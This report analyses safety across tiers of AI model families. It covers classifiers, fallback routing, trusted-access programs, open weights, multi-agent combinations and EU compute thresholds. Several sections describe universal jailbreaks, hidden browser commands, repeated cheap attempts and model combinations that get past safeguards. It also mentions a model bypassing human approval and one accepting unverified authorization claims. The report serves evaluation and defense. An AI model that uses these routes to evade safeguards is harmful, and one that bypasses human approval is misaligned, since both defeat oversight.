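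A proper experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them all the same safety training and run the same audit on each. It would also repeat the training with different random starting weights to measure how much the results vary by chance. The open Pythia models vary in size in roughly this way, but they had no safety training, so they can't show whether a small model learns to refuse or to resist attacks as well as a large one. An AI company could run the experiment with small models at modest cost. If behavior changed steadily with size, the company would have some basis for predicting one tier's behavior from another's.

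### Lighter behavior tests for smaller tiers

Anthropic tests the behavior of its smaller models less thoroughly than that of its flagships. It gave Haiku 4.5 a mostly automated assessment because the model did not advance the frontier. It also reported fewer alignment tests for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 because it considered Sonnet 5's risks "more bounded and predictable".

It is fair to say that a less capable model can do only limited damage, particularly when it has to hide its actions, but the claim that its behavior is predictable is harder to defend. Sonnet 5 was more likely than larger models to bypass human approval and much less likely to obey hidden commands in a browser, and neither result follows from its place in the family. Anthropic wrote of Haiku 5.5 that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk, and gave it the same "low" rating as Opus 5.5. Lower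 capability is therefore a weak reason to shorten an audit of how a model usually behaves.

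## Safeguards and access limits set by tier

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still answer some of them, so companies add other safeguards. They run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests, answers or the model's internal activity for dangerous content and can stop a reply. They also monitor for accounts that repeatedly attempt misuse, and restrict or close them. Trusted access programs give verified users a version of a model with fewer restrictions.

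Some of these layers are easier to share across a family than others. Account checks can cover every tier because they apply to the customer, whichever model the customer uses. Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a company has to repeat it for each tier that has its own weights. A classifier that reads text can serve the whole family, but one that reads a model's internal activity has to match that model.

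### What Sol, Terra and Luna share

| Safeguard | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topic classifier updated from earlier models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers that read internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning monitor that can block a reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Refusal training gave similar results across the GPT‑5.6 family. In OpenAI's biology tests, the three models responded safely to 94.3 to 95.0 percent of the most severe requests, slightly below GPT‑5.5's 95.8 percent. They wrongly refused at most 2.2 percent of harmless requests, while GPT‑5.5 refused 8.3 percent. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the models so that a request that gets past refusal training is less likely to get past the classifiers too.

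Every conversation with a GPT‑5.6 model goes through a two-stage check. A fast topic classifier first flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For those, a second model, trained to reason about safety, identifies which kind of threat, if any, the reply would contribute to, and blocks the reply if the risk is high.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and certain patterns in them suggest that the model is about to write something harmful. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system pauses the reply, runs a separate check on the content, and then resumes or stops the reply. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trained and tuned the classifiers separately for Sol and Terra.

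OpenAI explains Luna's lighter protection only in general terms, saying that safeguards match each model's capability profile. This fits Luna's lower hacking scores, but Luna has the same High ratings as Sol and Terra, so a reader might expect more evidence that its remaining safeguards are enough. On a set of difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of biology cases and 80.6 percent of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives one set of figures for the family, although Luna's system lacks a component that the other two have.

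A system that misses a fifth of difficult cybersecurity cases can still be useful, because an attack takes many requests. If an attacker needed three dangerous replies and the system had an independent 19.4 percent chance of missing each one, all three would get through 0.7 percent of the time. OpenAI expects serious hacking to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which would make the attacker's odds far worse.

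The calculation fails if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets many different prohibited requests past the safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search for such jailbreaks automatically. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks in the CyberGym hacking test using the best jailbreak from this search, compared with 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0 percent at first and zero after further fixes by OpenAI.

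That zero applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find more. The institute had help that real attackers lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy.

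Account enforcement matters most when an attacker gets past the other layers. OpenAI can add monitoring to a suspicious account, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban it. A business that builds a product on the API can give each of its users an identifier, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. Anthropic can also warn a user, or slow down, limit, suspend or close an account. It tells customers that a blocked reply does not by itself mean they broke the rules.

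These measures should cover every tier an account can reach. If OpenAI banned someone from Sol for developing exploits but still let them use Terra, they would lose little, because Terra is about as good as GPT‑5.5 at writing exploits.

### Why Haiku 5.5 has a mixture of safeguards

Anthropic gives its cheapest model the same biology safeguards as several larger ones, but lighter cyber safeguards.

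| Model | Biology safeguards | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | ASL‑2, the lightest here | Lighter than Haiku 5.5's |
| Haiku 5.5 | Same as Opus 5 | Lighter than Sonnet 5.5's |
| Sonnet 5 | Same as Opus 5 | Same as Opus 4.8's, lighter than Fable 5's |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Same as Opus 5 | Stricter than Haiku 5.5's |
| Opus 5.5 | Broader, same as Fable 5.1 | Stricter than Haiku 5.5's |

The biology column has two main levels above ASL‑2. The first uses automated filters to try to block help with making known weapons. Anthropic applies this level to Haiku 5.5 because it treats the model as CB‑1. The second level also restricts biology research that people could use for good or harm. Anthropic reserves it for models that are more able to help develop new weapons, including Opus 5.5. Anthropic estimates that neither Haiku 5.5 nor Sonnet 5.5 exceeds Opus 5 in this ability, so it doesn't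 apply the broader restrictions to them.

CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for a narrow set of high-risk cybersecurity requests. An earlier Anthropic support page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, covered only Opus and Sonnet. According to Help Net Security, Haiku 5.5 can do a wider range of defensive work than Sonnet 5.5, but its safeguards still block penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

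Anthropic explained this approach most clearly in Sonnet 5's system card, where it says that the model is much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5 and "thus" has safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5 includes safeguards against dangerous cyber use* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5's safeguards are less restrictive than Fable 5's for the same reason. Both Opus models are better at hacking than Sonnet 5, so Anthropic seems to set cyber safeguards for broad groups of models rather than fitting them exactly to each one.

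The cyber scores show why lighter safeguards can be enough for a weak model. With safeguards off, Sonnet 5.5 completed about 14 times as many multi-stage attacks as Haiku 5.5. If safeguards simply stopped a fixed share of attempts, Sonnet's would have to stop 93 percent, and Opus 5.5's 95 percent, to make those models no more useful to an attacker than Haiku without safeguards. The argument is weaker for simpler tasks, where Haiku performs closer to the larger models.

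Mistakes also have different consequences in the two fields. Programmers routinely look for security flaws, so a strict cyber filter on a cheap, widely used model would interrupt many legitimate users. OpenAI argues that broad access to cyber skills useful for both attack and defense is a net benefit for now, because models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Anthropic is more cautious about biology. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports the company's view that misuse of Fable in a field like biology could be catastrophic.

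Treating the two fields differently is reasonable as long as the company measures the model's ability in each. Haiku 5.5's weakness at hacking does not justify light biology safeguards, and its light cyber safeguards may not suit the next Haiku. Anthropic tightened both kinds of safeguard between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

### One model under two names

A company can restrict a capability without making a weaker model, as with Fable and Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards. A test that doesn't involve the safeguards can use either version. Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Mythos, so that classifiers would not hide what the model could do.

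A test of what ordinary users can get has to use Fable 5. Anthropic found in June that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers detected the requests and routed them to Opus 4.8. A reviewer who looked only at Fable 5's scores would underestimate the damage someone could do by bypassing the classifiers and reaching Mythos 5's much stronger exploit-writing ability.

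Before launch, Anthropic had testers try to break Fable 5's safeguards, including outsiders who were paid for successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but possible. This is encouraging, though the UK institute's success against GPT‑5.6 shows that such results can depend heavily on the testers and their level of access.

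Without classifiers, safety also depends more on the model's own judgment. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and is quicker to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so it must have the same tendencies, but its classifiers can block some of the resulting replies. A user who falsely claims permission to attack a system faces fewer barriers with Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic needs to verify who its users are before giving them access.

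### How fallback works

When a safeguard flags a request, the company can refuse it or send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic (2026) describes this arrangement in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable's extra classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and accelerating frontier AI development, and for attempts at distillation by outsiders.

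When a safeguard activates in the Claude apps, the request goes automatically to the newest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, the system blocks the request by default and returns the reason. Developers can write code to try another model or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically. Help Net Security reports that at launch the safeguards activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

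Sonnet 5.5 has a fallback too. Punto Informatico's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 blocca le richieste più pericolose* reports that users can find and fix bugs in their own code, but requests to write an exploit go to the older Sonnet 5. This is sensible because Sonnet 5 never completed an exploit in Anthropic's June tests. The system blocks seriously dangerous biology requests and distillation attempts rather than rerouting them.

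OpenAI leaves more of the choice of model to the user. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but they also block some harmless requests. A user whose request is blocked can retry it on a less capable model in ChatGPT or Codex.

Falling back to another model is less disruptive than refusing, because someone with a harmless question still gets an answer. That lets a company set its classifiers to flag more borderline requests. But the fallback model then receives an unusually high share of dangerous requests, so its safeguards have to be good. A reviewer cannot judge the flagship's safeguards without knowing which model answers in its place.

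The fallback model can also change while the flagship stays the same. Fable 5 sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 in June, and to Opus 5 by August. Opus 5 is better at hacking than Opus 4.8, so flagged cyber requests went to a more capable model after the change, though Opus 5's own safeguards still limit what the user gets. If a later Fable sent flagged requests to Opus 5.5, which matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many tests, rerouting them would reduce the capability available to the user very little, so nearly all the protection would have to come from Opus 5.5's own safeguards.

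In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic first said that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models and that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". On 11 June, it changed the card to describe a visible fallback to Opus.

A visible safeguard is much better for safety review than a hidden one. If a model gives worse answers on certain subjects without notice, an outside tester may mistake the safeguard for a lack of ability. A customer could also waste days on poor advice without learning that another model would have done better.

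### Complaints and fewer interventions

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers broad. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups: prohibited (which includes ransomware and data theft), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests could serve either attack or defense. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, but Anthropic says they also block some low-risk and benign requests as a "safety margin", which it made larger for Fable 5 than for its other models.

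A wide margin affects many harmless users because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 in every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier flags 95 of those along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 10,000 harmless requests would be flagged, making up 99 percent of all flagged requests.

Developers complained about these interruptions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Anthropic acknowledged in Fable 5's system card that it had put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision in order to launch sooner, and said it would improve precision later.

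In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported Anthropic's claim that users would see 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Some users could also see roughly 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. The biology improvement predates Fable 5.1, as Anthropic announced a cut of about 85 percent for Fable 5 in August, based on tests across its products.

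Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, and then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was unavailable for some professional research and drug development.

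The figures measure how much less often the safeguards interrupt people, but not how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still identified harmful content, but the reports give no detection rate before and after the change. In the example above, an 85 percent cut in false alarms would leave about 1,500 harmless requests flagged per million. That would be a clear improvement if the classifier still caught 95 of the 100 dangerous requests, but much more doubtful if it caught only 60. Companies should publish both the false alarm rate and the detection rate when they relax a safeguard.

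### Who can use the strongest versions

In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 mainly to members of Project Glasswing, a group of about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries that defend important software and infrastructure. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability limited to 200 organizations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He thinks defenders can keep up with attackers only if they can all use such a model on their own systems.

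Anthropic has since opened Mythos to more people. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access, which determine what users may do with the model.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals on a paid plan | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking reported flaws | No default limit |
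| Red Team Access | Organizations whose core work is offensive testing | Authorized penetration tests and exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | High-risk tests of those systems | Up to 25 |

Each access level covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so what users may do now depends more on their work than on the model's tier. A bug hunter with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 but may not develop exploits with it, while a testing firm with Red Team Access may develop them with the lower-tier Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level.

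Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team applicants also need evidence such as professional certifications, a record of discovered flaws or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews each Specialized application with the US government, but it moves Glasswing members to this top level without a new review for current models.

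Anthropic may turn down an organization if it cannot confirm the organization's identity, or if a government could force the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems, and using Claude on its customers' systems requires separate permission.

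These checks lower the risk of misuse, but they depend partly on trust because organizations confirm for themselves that they use measures such as strong login checks and, at the higher levels, staff background checks. A criminal could also steal an approved user's account, or an approved employee could misuse their access. To help detect such misuse, Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data.

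It is unclear whether the program covers Haiku. Help Net Security reports that security professionals can apply for reduced restrictions on Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic's program page lists only Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. If the page is right, a professional whose work Haiku blocks would have to switch to a stronger, more expensive model.

OpenAI has separate programs for cybersecurity and biology. Individuals can join Trusted Access for Cyber by verifying their identity, and organizations can apply for their teams. Individual members must also turn on extra account security to keep access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. The program allows work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, in environments where the user has permission. Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to organizations, and OpenAI verifies each one and reviews how it plans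 to use the model. Neither program turns off monitoring or allows the most dangerous requests.

The rules are tighter for GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI limits its full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Google likewise limits the version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails to vetted defenders. These limits let both companies sell their flagships widely while restricting the capabilities they consider most dangerous.

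### What changes when the weights are public

All these arrangements require the company to run the model on computers it controls. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A user who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the classifiers and just as easily avoid fallback and trusted access, and the developer has no account to suspend. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, and further training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

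OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, the company trained the larger model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach High in either field.

Testing an open-weight model after extra training is better than testing the version the company plans to publish, because it estimates what others could turn the model into. Testing the larger of two models this way also gives some assurance about the smaller one, as long as the extra training would not help the smaller model more. Companies could use the same method to decide whether to publish the weights of a lower tier while keeping the flagship private.

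Meta's Muse Glimmer, released with open weights in August 2026, raises the same issue. Meta can put filters around its own copy, but it cannot make other people use them. OpenAI has published an open-weight model for such filtering, gpt-oss-safeguard, and describes GPT‑5.6's reasoning monitor as similar to it. Businesses that want to run an open model responsibly can add such a monitor, but someone planning an attack has no reason to.

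Publishing a model's weights is also hard to reverse, because people can keep using the old version after the developer releases a safer one. By contrast, a company can change the safeguards on a model it hosts. Anthropic gave Opus 4 its strict safeguards as a precaution, and TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company could have lowered them later if further tests showed they were unnecessary. OpenAI tightened the safeguards on GPT‑5.6 when testers found new jailbreaks.

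Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, though for fewer people. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Offering the model under two names would not protect against this, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights.

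A small model may still be unsafe to publish. In the GPT‑5.6 family, even Luna, the cheapest tier, is rated High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's case for selling Luna depends on monitors and account checks that would no longer apply if the company released the weights.

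## What changes when tiers are used together or in large numbers

In most safety tests, one model attempts one task. But customers often use several models on the same job, or run a cheap model many times and keep the best result. Either approach can achieve more than any one of the models could in a single attempt.

### Large models that direct small ones

In the most common arrangement, a large model acts as the orchestrator. It splits a job into parts, gives each part to a subagent, and combines the results. Anthropic tested this arrangement in November 2025 on hard information-finding problems and reports the scores in its system card for Opus 4.5. The orchestrator could not search the web itself, so it directed subagents that searched in parallel.

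| Orchestrator | Subagents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, working alone | None | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Haiku subagents raised Opus's score by 12.2 points, which is 70 percent of the gain from using more copies of Opus. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since several subagents can process and generate more text than one model does.

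The choice of orchestrator mattered more than the choice of subagents. With Sonnet subagents, switching the orchestrator from Sonnet to Opus added 18.9 points. With Opus as the orchestrator, scores with the best and worst subagents differed by only 6.9 points. A system can therefore use a cheap tier for most of the searching and still perform much more like the flagship than like the cheap tier.

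Later gains from using several agents were smaller, partly because single models already scored so high. On the web-search test BrowseComp, Anthropic reports 83.73 percent for Opus 4.6 alone and 86.57 percent with several agents. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent alone and 93.3 percent when Anthropic let it create its own subagents. Five copies of Mythos 5 also beat one copy by 7.9 points at rebuilding programs from their documentation and compiled versions. Every agent in the Mythos tests was the same model, so those results don't show what mixing tiers adds.

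The 2026 figures for mixed tiers mostly concern cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Anthropic found Fable 5 kept 96 percent of its BrowseComp performance at 46 percent of the cost when it directed Sonnet 5 workers.

The small model can also direct the work. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a setup in which Haiku or Sonnet does the whole task and calls Opus for advice when it can't make progress. Opus usually returns a plan of 400 to 700 tokens. This advice raised Haiku's BrowseComp score from 19.7 to 41.2 percent, so a small amount of flagship output can make a large difference. OpenAI's programming tool also supports mixed teams, since users can choose a specific model for each custom agent (Willison, *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, 2026).

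### How the coordinating software affects the result

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, asked teams of agents to rebuild the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that planner agents divided up the work and worker agents wrote the code. The agents had no internet access and did not know about the test suite that Cursor used to grade them. The table also includes two costs from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

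| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.5 | $10,565 |

All four teams eventually passed the whole suite. Running Fable 5 without the cheaper model cost $20,057, nine times as much as using Fable 5 only for planning, although Cursor graded that run informally.

Cursor also ran the same four combinations with its older coordinating software. After four hours, teams using the old software had passed 11 to 77 percent of the tests, and teams using the new software had passed 73 to 85 percent. The models and the time limit were the same, so the improvement came from the software. Better software could therefore undermine an old rule-out even if the model's weights haven't changed.

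Large teams also fail in ways that a test of one agent would not reveal. With the old software, Grok agents made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, and their changes conflicted more than 70,000 times before Cursor paused the run. Two planners sometimes independently built the same component in different places. Cursor had also wanted to use GPT‑5.6 Sol, but Sol went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced. Lin thinks Sol was more sensitive to the wording of its instructions, and Cursor did not have time to adjust them.

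### Routers that choose the model

Some products choose a model for the user. When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, and users could influence it by asking the model to think hard. The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT‑5 seem much less capable. Anyone who tested GPT‑5 in ChatGPT that day may have judged it mainly by its weaker model.

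Small models can now route requests. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists routing among the model's uses, so the cheapest tier may decide which questions reach the flagship. With the advisor tool, Haiku or Sonnet decides when to consult Opus. This saves money, but a small model won't consult a larger one if it fails to detect that a question is beyond its ability.

A safety fallback also changes which model answers a request. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 instead.

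A router also makes it harder to give a product a single safety score. Suppose a fast model answers 2 percent of harmful requests and a reasoning model answers 0.5 percent. If the router sends 90 percent of all messages to the fast model, the product might seem to answer 1.85 percent of harmful requests. But if harmful requests tend to be complicated and only half of them go to the fast model, the real figure is 1.25 percent. A user who learned how to reach the fast model every time would get answers to 2 percent of harmful requests. A reviewer should therefore test each model separately and also measure where the router sends harmful requests.

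The advisor tool reports Opus's tokens separately, so a developer can see that Opus was used, but the developer's customers may see only the name of the finished product. If that product leaks someone's data, the incident report needs to list the name and version of every model involved so that people can tell which tier to fix.

### Buying many cheap attempts

A customer can also run a cheap model again and again. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

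1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 40 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 98% |

Opus 5.5 is priced 40 times higher than Haiku 5.5 on short prompts, so forty Haiku attempts may cost no more than one Opus attempt. At that ratio, a model that fails 95 percent of the time could have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once for the price of one flagship attempt.

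Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3 percent of the multi-stage cyber operations, and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6 percent. By the formula, if Haiku had an independent 3.3 percent chance on every attempt at every operation, it would match Opus's score after 34 attempts. At short-prompt prices, with the same number of tokens per attempt, those 34 attempts would cost 15 percent less than one attempt by Opus. But long operations may need prompts above 100,000 tokens, where Opus is only eight times as expensive as Haiku. The 34 attempts would then cost more than four times as much as one by Opus.

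A price cut can increase risk even if the model stays the same. Haiku 5.5 costs on average 75 percent less than Haiku 4.5, so the same budget buys four times as many attempts. For a task with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, going from 40 attempts to 160 raises the chance of at least one success from 33 to 80 percent.

### Why the formula usually overstates the risk

Repetition doesn't help if the model lacks a skill that the task requires. A 5 percent average score could mean that the model has a small chance at every task, or that it can do a few tasks and not the rest.

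| How a 5 percent average comes about | Tasks solved at least once in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 87% |
| 10% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 49% |
| 50% chance on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% |
| Certain success on a twentieth of the tasks, none on the rest | 5% |

Companies often publish only the average, which is consistent with all four rows. For example, if the 410 V8 runs that Help Net Security reported for Haiku 5.5 were ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, all four successes could have come from one easy flaw, and more attempts at the other 40 might never work. Publishing the number of successes on each task would show which row applies.

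Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reason, such as misreading the instructions. Anthropic's results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office, data and web tasks, show how much the formula can exaggerate. Anthropic gave each model three tries and says about a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published. The last column allows for this by assuming the model has the same chance of success on each remaining task.

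| Model | Average score on one try | Solved at least once in three tries | Formula's prediction | Prediction if a quarter are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 54.6% | 79% | 68% |
| Fable 5 | 61.7% | 68.5% | 94% | 75% |

Even the adjusted predictions are too high. Sonnet 4.5 gained twice as much from the extra tries as Fable 5 did, but it still solved fewer tasks in three tries than Fable 5 solved on average in one.

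Using different models makes the attempts more independent. Lin found that when Cursor's agents checked each other's work, no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but reviewers with different models and information caught more together. Attempts spread across several tiers might therefore solve more problems than the same number of attempts by one tier.

Finally, someone has to recognize the successful attempt. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one of the 40 at random still has only a 5 percent chance of picking a right one. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every right answer and 10 percent of the wrong ones. In 40 attempts, it will accept about two right answers and four wrong ones, so only about a third of those will be right.

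Repeated attempts are more of a concern in hacking than in biology, because a program can often confirm within seconds that an exploit works, while checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks and expensive materials. A reviewer should therefore give cheap models many attempts at cyber tasks and report the results for one attempt and for many.

Retrying helps much more when the model can check each step. A model might have a 90 percent chance of completing each step of a task. If it can recognize a failed step and retry it once, its success rate per step rises to 99 percent, and it finishes 74 percent of 30-step tasks instead of 4 percent. The retries add about 10 percent to the number of step attempts in a completed run. Restarting the whole task would take about 31 attempts to reach the same chance of success. An orchestrator that checks its subagents' work can correct errors in this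 way, which may be why a strong orchestrator adds so much.

When a company hosts a model, repeated misuse also gives the company more chances to notice. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and an independent 5 percent chance of getting the account banned, the attacker is as likely to lose the account first as to succeed first. That protection weakens if the attacker can open new accounts, and it doesn't exist for an open-weight model.

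### Testing the family as one system

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even if each one seems safe when tested separately, and recommended that red-teaming cover more than single models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which cites it, covers testing defenses against people who conceal what they are doing. Both problems are good reasons for a company to monitor a customer's activity across all its tiers together.

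Ordinary products give another reason to test combinations. A finding that a flagship lacks a dangerous capability can cover a weaker model working alone, but not a team of models that performs better than the flagship. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in the Opus 4.5 system card, where it judged that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher but that models with highly effective supporting software might plausibly be close to doing so.

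Safeguards can also be uneven within a team. A customer who had Opus 4.5 direct Haiku 4.5 would have had one model with ASL‑3 protections and another with only ASL‑2. If Opus 5.5 plans a job and Haiku 5.5 reads the web pages, hidden commands first reach Haiku, the less resistant model. Using more subagents also raises the risk. If ten subagents each meet a hidden command and each has an independent 1 percent chance of obeying, there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one obeys.

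One objection to testing a family as a system is that customers also combine models from different companies. In Cursor's cheapest combination, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 planned the work and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 wrote the code. The Decoder reports that Composer is based on Kimi K2.5. A test of Claude models alone would not have included this combination, and Anthropic's safeguards cannot monitor what Composer does.

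Family tests are still useful despite this limit. A company can test the combinations it sells and recommends, and it can test its flagship as the orchestrator of a cheap model from another developer. The second kind of test could reveal much of what a mixed team can do, because the orchestrator made the most difference in Anthropic's search test. A business that combines several companies' models should test the finished product itself, because it may be the only one that can see all the parts.

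The other objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Four Claude tiers make 16 pairs of orchestrator and subagent. The nine current Claude, GPT and Gemini models listed earlier make 81, and with three effort settings each they make 729. Cursor ran only four combinations and left the full set for later. At the prices Cursor paid, one run of each of the 81 pairs would cost about $110,000 to $860,000. A large company could afford that for an automated test, but not an uplift trial with human volunteers for every pair.

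A company doesn't need to test every pair. If the strongest pair stays well below a threshold, weaker pairs probably do too. But stronger pairs don't always score higher. Opus scored slightly higher with Haiku subagents than with Sonnet ones, so a company should also test the combination its customers use most, as well as its cheapest model given many attempts. It should repeat these tests when the coordinating software improves substantially, even if the models haven't changed.

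## What laws and regulators count as one model

A law has to define which models it covers, whereas a company can choose which of its models to review together. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their thresholds differ, and it is often unclear how much of the compute used for a flagship model counts toward the smaller models trained using it.

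Suppose a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue sells a family of three language models in all four places. It trains the two smaller ones by distillation from the flagship, starting each from random weights.

| Tier | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Operations | Share of the EU threshold (10²⁵) | Share of the state threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 1 trillion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30 times | 3 times |
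| Middle | 200 billion | 33 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 times | 40% |
| Small | 30 billion | 28 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 5% |

The operation counts are calculated with a common approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give for some large language models. The counts include only the operations used to adjust each model's own weights.

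### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places basic duties on companies that sell general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission treats the use of more than 10²³ operations in training as a sign that a language-generating model belongs in this group. All three invented models exceed that level, so the company has to document each one, inform businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

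Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training begins. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

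The flagship and the middle model were each trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The company can argue that the middle model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark scores, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need managing.

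The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A mid-tier model would therefore have a better chance of an exemption if the company released it after that level had risen, even if it could do just as much harm. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem in biology by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

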